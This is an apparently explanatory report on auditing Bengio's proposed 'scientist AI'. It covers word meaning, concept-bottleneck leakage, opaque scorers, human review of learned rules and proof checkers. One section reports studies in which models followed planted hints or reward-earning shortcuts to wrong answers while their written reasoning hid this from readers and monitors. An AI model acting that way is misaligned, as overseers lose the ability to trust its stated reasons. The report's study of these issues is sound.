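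### Doubts about the proposal

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that building a formal language that maps onto reality is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, since researchers have tried for decades. The 2026 design avoids part of this difficulty by accepting ordinary sentences without formal definitions, but it therefore lacks definitions that could settle a dispute about what a sentence covers.

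The post also argues that a system can't work out what causes what from data unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. This matters for meaning because a fact is anchored partly by its place among the causes of what people write. A commenter replied that a system could start by assuming that people are usually right when they talk about causes, and use causal words roughly as they do. The next reply objected that such a system would only index human knowledge. That goes too far, because people can keep using a word for the same thing while changing their theory of it. Doctors in 1980 and doctors today mean the same condition by "stomach ulcer" but disagree about its usual cause. Shared usage gives less guidance, though, the further a discovery is from anything people have discussed.

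After Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a listener asked him which part of the programme might prove hardest. Bengio answered that the meaning of latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but he could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. Such tests would catch meanings peculiar to the system. They would be less useful against the competent-doctor reading, because an ordinary language model has also learned from what people write and may share that reading.

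In the same talk, he argued that the worst a fully trained system could do is fail to share something it knows, and that people could trust its confident answers. That assurance covers only the statement as the system interprets it. An answer of 0.95 for "The patient is stable" may be honest if the system takes the sentence to describe the chart, even though a reader takes it to describe the patient.

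Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2026 paper that isolated misreadings are not dangerous, because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To allow severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of them. If each misjudgement had a probability of 0.01 and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

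A single misread word can cause thousands of errors, so those errors are not independent. If the guardrail took "The user is at risk" to mean "The user says that he is at risk", it would misjudge every at-risk user who doesn't say so. The probability of that one misreading might be one in a thousand or one in ten, but it is certainly nowhere near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading that lines up with a harm would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because training never rewards a misreading for the harm it permits. The misreading of "at risk" could arise without that reward, as long as it is short and fits the training data.

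### How consistently today's models use words

Tests of existing language models show how far training on text alone gets a system towards consistent meanings. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues presented consistency checks for models that make forecasts. They ask a model for the probability of an event, then for the probabilities of its negation, a paraphrase, a consequence and various combinations. They measure inconsistency partly by how much money a bettor could make from it. If a model gives 0.6 to a strike next month and 0.5 to no strike, a bettor can sell it both bets for a total of 1.10 and pay out 1.00 whatever happens. Models that did better on the checks also tended to forecast better on questions whose answers came later. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when nobody knows the truth yet.

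Also in 2025, Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues tested language models on statements that combined facts from large databases using "and", "or" and "not". The models often gave contradictory answers, particularly on complicated combinations, and further training made them more consistent. A scientist AI should do better because it is trained to avoid such contradictions. But a consistent AI can understand a sentence differently from its reader. It could take every medical sentence to be about the patient's chart rather than the patient and still pass all the checks.

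A reader who doubts what a system means by a word can ask it for a definition, but the definition helps only if the system uses the word that way. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed roughly 40% of the tasks that required them to write or edit an example. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. People who can define a rhyme scheme this well rarely make that mistake, so a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person.

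Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers could use a language model's explanation of its answer to one request to predict what it would do with a slightly different one. The explanations helped readers predict how the model would summarise news, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. This is discouraging for the doctor, who needs to know how the system will apply "stable" to a patient unlike the ones it has described. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

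### Minimal pairs

Bengio and colleagues recommend stress tests built from minimal pairs, which are two queries that differ in a single respect. They name the kinds of pair and leave the testing to whoever builds a system. Applied to the patient, the tests might look like this:

| What the test compares | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and the fact claimed | "The nurse wrote that the patient is stable" and "The patient is stable", before and after adding that the monitor was unplugged all night | The added detail lowers only the probability of the fact |
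| Paraphrases and translations | "The patient is stable" and "L'état du patient est stable" | Equal probabilities |
| Contradictory statements | "The patient is stable" and "The patient is deteriorating rapidly" | The probabilities add up to at most 1 |
| A statement and its consequence | "The patient is stable" and "The patient is alive" | The consequence is at least as probable |
| A subject known almost only from claims | "The general ordered the retreat" and "The general's rival wrote that he ordered the retreat" | The rival's motives affect how far the claim supports the fact |

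The first test needs the monitor to be unplugged. A chart entry is usually good evidence about a patient, so the system could otherwise reasonably give both sentences a high probability. The test has to supply a reason to distrust the claim and then check that the system lowers its probability only for the fact.

Testers can write such pairs only where they know the right answer, and there the competent-doctor reading gives the right answer too. Passing the tests would rule out crude misreadings but not a reading that fails only where the testers would also be fooled. Developers could narrow the gap by using cases where a later measurement, such as an autopsy, showed that the doctors were wrong, and giving the system only the evidence the doctors had at the time. A system that just reproduced the doctors' conclusions would repeat their mistakes, so one that predicted the autopsy results clearly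 better than they did would have to be tracking something about the patients. This test isn't available for intentions, because no autopsy can reveal what a manufacturer intended.

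## What can be audited when a neural network scores the readable hypotheses?

Even if a reader and a scientist AI interpret a sentence the same way, the reader may not be able to tell why the system assigns it a high probability. In an audit, a person, or a tool the person trusts, checks whether a system's stated reasons are sound and whether they produced its answer. A scorer is executable if it is code that a person can run and read, and opaque if it is a neural network.

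Suppose a village well sometimes contains harmful bacteria, and the village has 100 weekly water tests. One hypothesis is "Slurry from the farm gets into the well after heavy rain", and the other is "The old septic tank leaks into the well". One scoring network gives every test result a probability of 0.500 under both hypotheses, so the tests don't favour either. Another network gives each result a probability of 0.500 under the septic tank hypothesis but 0.553 under the slurry hypothesis. The log probabilities differ by about 0.1 nats (natural-log units) per test.

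Over 100 tests, the difference adds up to 10 nats. The second network therefore favours slurry by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, although the wording of both hypotheses is the same. Under a length-based prior, the septic tank hypothesis would have to be about 14 bits shorter to offset this. A reader could see and dispute that difference in length, but would not notice 0.553 instead of 0.500 on a single test.

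If the network's errors were random and independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical total would be 0.1 × √100 = 1 nat, which changes the odds by a factor of less than three. But a network may score one sentence too high on every test, for example because it was trained on a lot of text about slurry. More tests don't help then, because the error grows as fast as the evidence.

A villager can read both hypotheses, check the test results and repeat the multiplication, but she can't find out why the network gave 0.553. An executable scorer might contain the line "bacteria are present with probability 0.6 if more than 30 mm of rain fell in the last three days, and otherwise with probability 0.1". She could then recompute every likelihood from the rainfall records and dispute the 0.6. Ellis's system used a language model, itself a neural network, to translate its sentences into code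 of this kind, which people could read.

### A language model as the scorer

WorldLLM, the system that Levy and colleagues built, leaves out the translation into code. Its task is to predict events in a text game. The player walks between objects, picks them up and releases them onto others. Water turns a seed into a plant, a grown plant turns a baby cow into a cow, and a baby elephant needs two grown plants. After each action the game prints a sentence such as "The objects transform into the potato", which the system has to predict. It learns in a loop:

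1. A program plays the game and records 150 events.
2. A language model, called the Scientist, reads the events and the current rules and writes a new set of rules in English.
3. A language model, called the Statistician, receives the new rules in its prompt and gives a probability for each recorded sentence. The sum of the logarithms is the score.
4. The system adopts the new rules if they score higher than the old ones. If they score lower by *d* nats, it adopts them with probability e⁻ᵈ.

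Steps 2 to 4 run five times on each batch of events, and the whole loop runs 400 times. Levy and colleagues used the same small model, Phi-3-mini, for both roles. They gave all rules the same prior, so the Statistician's score alone determines which rules the system adopts. A set of rules that scores 0.1 nats worse per event falls 15 nats behind over 150 events, and the system would adopt it about once in three million attempts.

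To test the rules, Levy and colleagues had the Statistician rank the sentences that the game allows after each action. The table shows how often the correct sentence was among the top three. In one version, a program written by the researchers collected events in the same mix as in the test. In the other, a program explored the game by itself and was rewarded for finding events that the Statistician predicted badly.

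| Event | No rules | Rules learned from an ideal mix of events | Rules learned from the program's own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to an object | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Holding one object | 100% | 94% | 67% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 94% | 74% |
| Growing a small animal | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| Growing a large animal | 0% | 46% | 29% |

The rules clearly helped with growing plants and less reliably with animals, though only three of the 168 test events involve a large animal. Fine-tuning the same model on the recorded events, which stores what it learns in the weights, gave 100% in every row. The researchers then reworded the game's messages, so that "The objects transform into the potato" became "The potato results from combining the objects". The rules no longer helped with any kind of growth, while the fine-tuned model still got 7% to 67%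 of these events right.

The content of the rules may explain this. Many only repeat past events, such as going to the water and then standing on it. One set the system adopted mentions bears, mice and wolves, none of which exist in the game. It also includes a rule that giving water to a "gentle creature" such as a cow makes it grow, which is false, because animals need plants. Levy and colleagues state that WorldLLM's aim was to find theories that improve the model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories".

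A false rule can raise the score by teaching the Statistician how the game words its messages. In an example with a growing plant, the rules raised the probability of every possible outcome, including the wrong ones, though the correct one stayed ahead. Suppose the game can print four sentences after some action. Without rules, the Statistician gives the correct one 0.02 and each of the others 0.01, and the remaining 0.95 goes to sentences that the game never prints. With rules, it gives the correct one 0.36 and each of the others 0.18. The score for this event rises by 2.9 nats, but the correct sentence still has 40% of the probability given to the four possible sentences, so the rules haven't helped the Statistician predict what the action does.

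A better score would compare the possible outcomes, as the ranking test does. This is practical in a game with a short list of legal events, but not for most questions about the real world.

Phi-3-mini is a small model, and preliminary experiments by Levy and colleagues suggest that a larger one writes better rules. A stronger scorer might also reject the rule about watering cows. But a reader would find it no easier to inspect why it scored one set of rules above another.

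### Answers that must pass through named concepts

WorldLLM gives readable rules to an opaque network but doesn't control how the network uses them. In the stricter arrangement of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one network turns a knee x-ray into scores for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a second network grades the severity of arthritis from these scores alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct the score, and the grade changes accordingly.

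The researchers also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two networks in three ways and compared them with an ordinary network:

| Model | Typical error in the arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Answer network trained on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Answer network trained on the predicted concept scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
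| Both networks trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds. Simulating an expert who corrected some of the wrong concepts made the models substantially more accurate than the ordinary network. Training both networks together recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds, because the model could adjust its version of the concepts to help predict the answer.

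An adjusted concept may no longer match its name. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and another to tell from these two scores whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right half of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

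The information leaked through the size of the scores. A nine may look a little like a four and get a score of 0.02 for "four", while a zero gets 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but an image's scores together reveal roughly where it lies among the other images, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places. This happened even though the concept network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

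Leakage can be much larger if the networks train together and a relevant concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of the numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Knowing only whether those two numbers were positive would give an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

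A doctor who read such a model would draw the wrong conclusions. The score for "tremors" may help to predict Parkinson's disease only because it also reflects the patient's age or the type of sensor.

### Attempts to stop the leak

Rounding every score to yes or no is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50% on datasets whose concepts give no information about the answer, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the data than expected. Twenty such concepts have about a million possible combinations, enough to give nearly every photograph in a typical collection its own code.

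In 2022, Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez traced leakage to two causes. The list of concepts may leave out something the answer depends on, and the concept network may treat related concepts as independent. They kept the concept values yes-or-no, predicted each concept using the earlier ones, and added an explicit side channel for whatever the named concepts didn't cover. The side channel makes it clear that part of the answer comes from outside the named concepts, but that part remains opaque.

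Researchers have also learned to measure leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer *y* for someone who already knows the true yes-or-no concepts *c*:

I(*y*; ĉ | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | ĉ, *c*)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores remove at least 0.11 bits of it.

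These measurements are necessary because accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can predict every concept correctly and still leak, for instance by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". It trains two simple classifiers on the concepts least related to the answer, one using the true concepts and the other using the model's scores. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separately measures what each score reveals about the answer and about the other concepts. It compares pairs of models that have similar ordinary test results but leak by different amounts.

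The step from concepts to answer can also be opaque. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with small decision trees over yes-or-no concepts, with competitive accuracy. The trees can also be used to choose which concepts an expert with little time should check, and correcting those concepts improved the results significantly on four datasets.

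*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let the answer network bypass the concepts, and that closing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy. The problem is again an incomplete vocabulary. When the named concepts don't contain enough information, a designer can accept a worse answer or let part of it depend on information outside the concepts.

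The 2026 scientist AI design avoids one of these leaks. The system draws each explanatory statement as true or false and passes on only that value, so the next step can't pick up extra information from a score such as 0.02. It also conditions each draw on the earlier ones, much as Havasi's model does. But information can still bypass the statements, because the last step estimates the probability of the answer given both the question's context *x* and the drawn truth values *z*. The Predictor, the network that supplies the probabilities, can therefore use the context in ways that don't appear in the statements.

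### Written reasons that leave out the real one

Reasoning models such as o1 can bypass their readable reasoning even more easily, because nothing forces the answer to depend on the steps they write out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often those steps leave out something that changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

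They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases, so a reader would usually have seen only a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

These models are from early 2025, and the shares may differ for newer ones. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a task is too hard to do without written steps, models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing from a monitor that reads the steps. So written reasons are most trustworthy when the model needs them to do the task, but a reader usually can't tell whether it does.

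### The argument that a misleading explanation has a cost

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that explanations from their system would be harder to fake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The Explainer has to name the statements that an answer relies on.
2. The Predictor, and not the Explainer, judges how probable each statement is, so the Explainer can't make a statement more probable by wording it persuasively.
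3. The final answer is computed from these probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the Predictor's judgements of the statements, so the statements have to help it predict the data.
5. An argument that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency.

They conclude that when an underestimate of harm comes with an explanation, the explanation can't be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free".

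Suppose the village council asks whether somebody will fall ill if it reopens the well. Assume that, given all the evidence, slurry has reached the well with probability 0.30, and that somebody falls ill with probability 0.5 if it has and 0.01 if it hasn't. The correct answer is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.157. The table compares this with three ways in which a system could give 0.02 instead:

| Explanation | Statement | Probability that it is true | Illness if true | Illness if false | Averaged answer | Direct answer |
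|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Slurry has reached the well | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Contradictory | Slurry has reached the well | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.02 |
| Consistent but wrong | Slurry has reached the well | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Irrelevant | The pump works | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The argument works well against the contradictory explanation, because anyone who asks the question both ways will find the discrepancy.

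The consistent but wrong explanation passes every check within its own row. It is still better than a bare 0.02, because the error is now in a sentence about slurry, which the council can check by inspecting the farm's drains. The explanation may also conflict with the system's other answers, such as those about bacteria in the neighbouring wells. To avoid those conflicts, the network would have to be wrong about the wells and the rainfall records as well, and each further error could conflict with more data.

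The two errors in this row may add very little to the training loss. Together they add less than one nat compared with the correct probabilities, so if one training question in a million concerned this well, they would raise the average loss by less than a millionth of a nat. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that questions about harm make up at least a fixed share of the training. That share would have to cover everything that could go wrong, and the well is a tiny part of that.

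Contrary to step 5, the irrelevant explanation breaks no rule of probability. Illness is equally probable whether or not the pump works, so the statement about the pump contributes nothing. A reader who saw only "The pump works (0.95)" might feel reassured, so an explanation should always show both probabilities of illness, which reveal that the pump doesn't matter. The council can also supply its own statement. If it asks about slurry and the network gives the three correct probabilities, the averaged answer is 0.157, which visibly conflicts with 0.02.

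### One network in every role

Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor as a verifier of the Explainer's arguments. The Predictor can reject a bad proposal, but nothing checks the Predictor in the same way, because it supplies every probability in the table. Suppose farmers wrote most of the reports about wells in the training data and played down the danger of slurry. If the Predictor hasn't learned to discount these reports, it will underestimate all the related probabilities, including those of slurry, illness and bacteria in the neighbouring wells. Agreement between the direct and averaged answers would then be weak evidence that either is right, because both would share the same bias.

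The argument doesn't cover direct answers, although Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for direct and averaged ones. A direct answer takes one pass through the network instead of the many needed for an averaged one, so operators who need quick answers, such as those running a guardrail that checks thousands of outputs an hour, would be tempted to use it.

Operators could instead use averaged answers wherever the stakes are high and publish every statement, drawn value and probability. Anyone could then repeat the arithmetic to check that the published number follows from the published steps, although the probabilities would remain unexplained.

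Bengio and colleagues consider whether the network could contain a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the process's goals would either show up in the explanations or require many errors that fit together, which they expect to be rare, as in the example of the mental-health chatbot. The second part of this reply doesn't depend on anyone reading the explanations, so reading them can't confirm it.

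### Checks on an opaque scorer

Auditors can test a scorer without understanding its weights. Four approaches have different blind spots:

| Approach | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network with code | Any step from hypothesis to likelihood that a reader finds wrong | A bad translation that the reader overlooks, and hypotheses that nobody can turn into code |
| Check that the answers are consistent | Explanations that don't match the answer | Errors that fit together |
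| Compare scorers trained separately | Errors peculiar to one network | Errors that all the networks learned from the same data |
| Change a statement and see whether the answer moves | Statements that have no effect | False statements that do have an effect |

Code gives the strongest check, because two people who run the same program on the same records get the same likelihood, so any disagreement can be traced to a visible difference in the code. But many hypotheses contain words like "smelly" or "neglected" that a program can't evaluate. For these, a network could supply the judgement and code could do the rest, as in DeepProbLog. The villager could test the network by smelling some of the water samples herself.

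Consistency checks, like those that Paleka and colleagues ran on forecasts, would catch the contradictory explanation of the well but not the consistent one.

Scoring hypotheses with several networks helps only if the networks make different errors. Suppose each of three networks ranks two hypotheses wrongly in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases. If half of each network's errors are shared because all three have read the same misleading texts, they are wrong together in at least 5% of cases. In the well example, a network trained only on laboratory measurements would be a better check than one trained on a slightly different selection of the same reports.

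Changing a statement tests whether it affects the answer. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a system captions an image, and a text classifier then classifies it from the caption alone. The researchers took images from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, including from 60.6% to 72.8% on one collection of flower photographs. The classifier clearly responds to the words, but the researchers chose each addition knowing the right answer, so the test doesn't show how often the original words had decided the outcome.

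The same kind of test could separate the two effects in WorldLLM. An auditor could replace a true rule about seeds with a similarly worded false one and recompute the score. If the score hardly fell, the Statistician had been using the rule mainly as a sample of the game's language.

To audit a scientist AI's answer for the well, the council should fix the statement that slurry has reached the well as true and then as false. The answers would be 0.5 and 0.01, and the gap shows how much the answer depends on the slurry. Deleting the statement would be a poor test because, by the law of total probability, the correct answer is 0.157 whether the system averages over the slurry or never mentions it. A perfectly consistent system would therefore give the same answer after the deletion. Fixing the statement doesn't show whether slurry has reached the well, so somebody still has to inspect the drains.

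## Can people check a theory that they can read?

Inspecting the farm's drains settles one statement about one well, but a scientist AI might rely on thousands. An auditor would have to understand what each statement implies, notice the wrong ones, and have time to check enough of them. Researchers have tested the first two abilities, mostly with theories that fit on one screen.

Many of these experiments start from a scale that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data, and a strong learner also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends the same test for automated science, counting a hypothesis as comprehensible if people can use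 it correctly.

### Rules that helped

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They disguised the "grandparent" relation as chemistry, replacing family members with invented substances and "grandparent" with "exothermic". A rule learner called Metagol used a few examples to find the four rules that define the relation.

The participants were 43 undergraduates who could read logic programs. Of the 22 who first looked for the rule themselves, one found it. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly, which rose to 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rules. A second group, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

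This is a large gain, but the rules were short and correct. The students could score well by following them, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

In another experiment, 78 students worked with rules for four family relations, which the researchers had renamed "p". The rules were easier to use when they contained familiar words such as "mother" instead of meaningless labels. Adding a relation p1, meaning "parent", did not help in general. It cut the definition of great-grandparents from eight rules to three, but even there the benefit was only marginally significant. Students who worked out what "p" stood for did much better. On the recursive rules for "ancestor", the 32 who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of seven, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who named it wrongly.

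### Rules that did harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that a correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. The researchers taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players win by taking either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned a winning strategy, which the researchers explained in text and pictures. They analysed 58 online participants of average initial skill. During training, half saw only which moves were right, and the other half also saw the explanations.

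The explanations helped participants on new positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). They made no difference on positions winnable in one move, and participants who had read them got worse on positions that took three moves to win (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if following it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. For example, anyone can spot a win in one move, so a rule for it doesn't help. The explanation must also be small enough to absorb, which they measure by the number of theories of the same size that a learner could have written. Their setting allows 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules, so there are 32ⁿ theories with *n* rules. Judging by how people described their own moves, the online participants could manage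 about two rules (1,024 theories) and a small group of students about four (about a million). The three-move strategy takes seven (about 34 billion). Ai and colleagues estimated these limits from the same experiment that the limits are meant to explain, so the idea needs a test on new people.

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. A long theory may therefore be easier to audit if its simplest definitions come first.

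Some kinds of complexity are harder for readers than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked people to use rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether it would still be right if one fact changed. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did in every task, for both foods and medicines. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that extra lines and new concepts slowed readers much more than repetition did. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested 1,000 people and found that accuracy fell as people had to carry out more operations.

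These results are evidence against a prior based only on length, since readers may do better with a longer theory that repeats familiar conditions than with a shorter one full of new words.

### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

An auditor has to notice errors as well as follow rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone received the same apartments and predictions, but the formula used either two or eight features, and participants either saw it or didn't.

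The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than the others did. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct this mistake than those who couldn't.

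Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. An auditor could likewise write down her own answer first and have a program flag unusual cases.

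Fluent explanations from a language model don't necessarily help either. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults roughly in half. A rule learner found this strategy, and language models explained it in plain English. Of the 144 participants analysed, 40 studied only examples, 62 studied examples with the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts.

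The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits, or on two similar tasks about water pipes and ordered lists. The expert explanations did help people who had started well on circuits, but this comes from an exploratory analysis of 56 people. Language-model judges had rated the machine explanations above the templates that earlier studies had used successfully. For one of the three lessons, some explanations that the judges scored highly contained a critical error, which the researchers caught by reading them. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may explain and judge better. Still, an auditor shouldn't accept a language model's rating of an explanation as evidence that people will understand it or that it is correct.

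### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a scientist AI's theory of medicines contains 10,000 statements. An auditor picks 300 at random, checks them, and finds no fault. If 1% of the statements were faulty, a sample of this size would miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are faulty, which still allows almost 100 faulty statements. Finding rarer faults takes much more reading:

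| Faulty statements among 10,000 | Statements to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Working time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 295 | Just over a week |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 11 weeks |
| 1 | 9,500 | About 40 weeks |

The calculation assumes that she notices every faulty statement she reads, and the apartment experiments give reason to doubt this. If she notices only half, then finding no faults in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit for the whole theory at about 200 faulty statements instead of 100. She can estimate the share she notices by asking a colleague to hide 20 false statements in the sample. If she finds 12, the share is about 60%, and the limit is about 170. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 statements, and real faults may be harder to spot than invented ones.

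A scientist AI would also attach a probability to each statement, so a false statement does not always mean the system made a mistake. Among 300 statements that the system rates at 0.95, about 15 should be false, and any number from 8 to 22 would be unsurprising. If 30 were false, the system would be overconfident.

Sampling is weakest against faults that arise only from statements in combination. Take these two:

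- "An adult with a headache can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day."
- "An adult with a cold can take one sachet containing 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day."

Two statements in a medical theory might each recommend 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual adult limit, one for colds and the other for headaches. A patient with a cold and a headache who follows both takes 8 grams. A theory of 10,000 statements contains about 50 million pairs, and a random sample of 300 statements contains only 44,850 of those pairs, fewer than one in a thousand. If 100 pairs conflict like this, the chance that the sample includes even one complete pair is about 9%, and the auditor would still have to think of reading the two statements together.

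She could sample the system's recommendations instead. A plan with 8 grams of paracetamol is wrong however many statements led to it. But 300 correct recommendations again rule out only error rates above about 1%, and patients with an unusual combination of illnesses may make up far less than 1% of cases.

### What a proof checker adds

A program can examine all 50 million pairs. A proof checker such as Lean can also confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, however long the argument is. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

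Somebody still has to translate the conclusion into the checker's language. Suppose the pharmacists want a proof that no plan exceeds 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Here are two translations, in which *m* stands for a product in the plan:

dose(*m*) ≤ 4 for every *m*

Σ dose(*m*) ≤ 4, summed over every *m*

The pharmacists mean the second. The first is true of the patient with a cold and a headache, who takes 4 grams from each product, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Other mistranslations are harder to see. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. So if a child's weight is entered as 0, a rule that the daily dose divided by body weight must not exceed 60 mg per kilogram is satisfied at any dose.

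Such errors have been common. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into the formal language of Isabelle, another proof checker. Models have improved greatly since then, but existing formal statements can also be wrong. In 2025, Azim Ospanov and colleagues re-examined miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 problems in both English and formal versions, and found that the two versions didn't match for more than half of the problems. Even a translator that got 99% of statements right would mistranslate about 100 of the 10,000 in the theory of medicines.

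On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that it revised 14 more. At least 17 manuscripts therefore had faults, and there may be others whose faults nobody found so quickly. Lean would reject a step that a sign error had made false, but more than half of the main results had no Lean version to check.

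Human readers had trouble with the manuscripts too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is one person's reaction to one paper, but it shows that even an expert may be unable to follow an argument written in ordinary mathematical language. A formal proof of the same result might show that it is true without helping him understand why.

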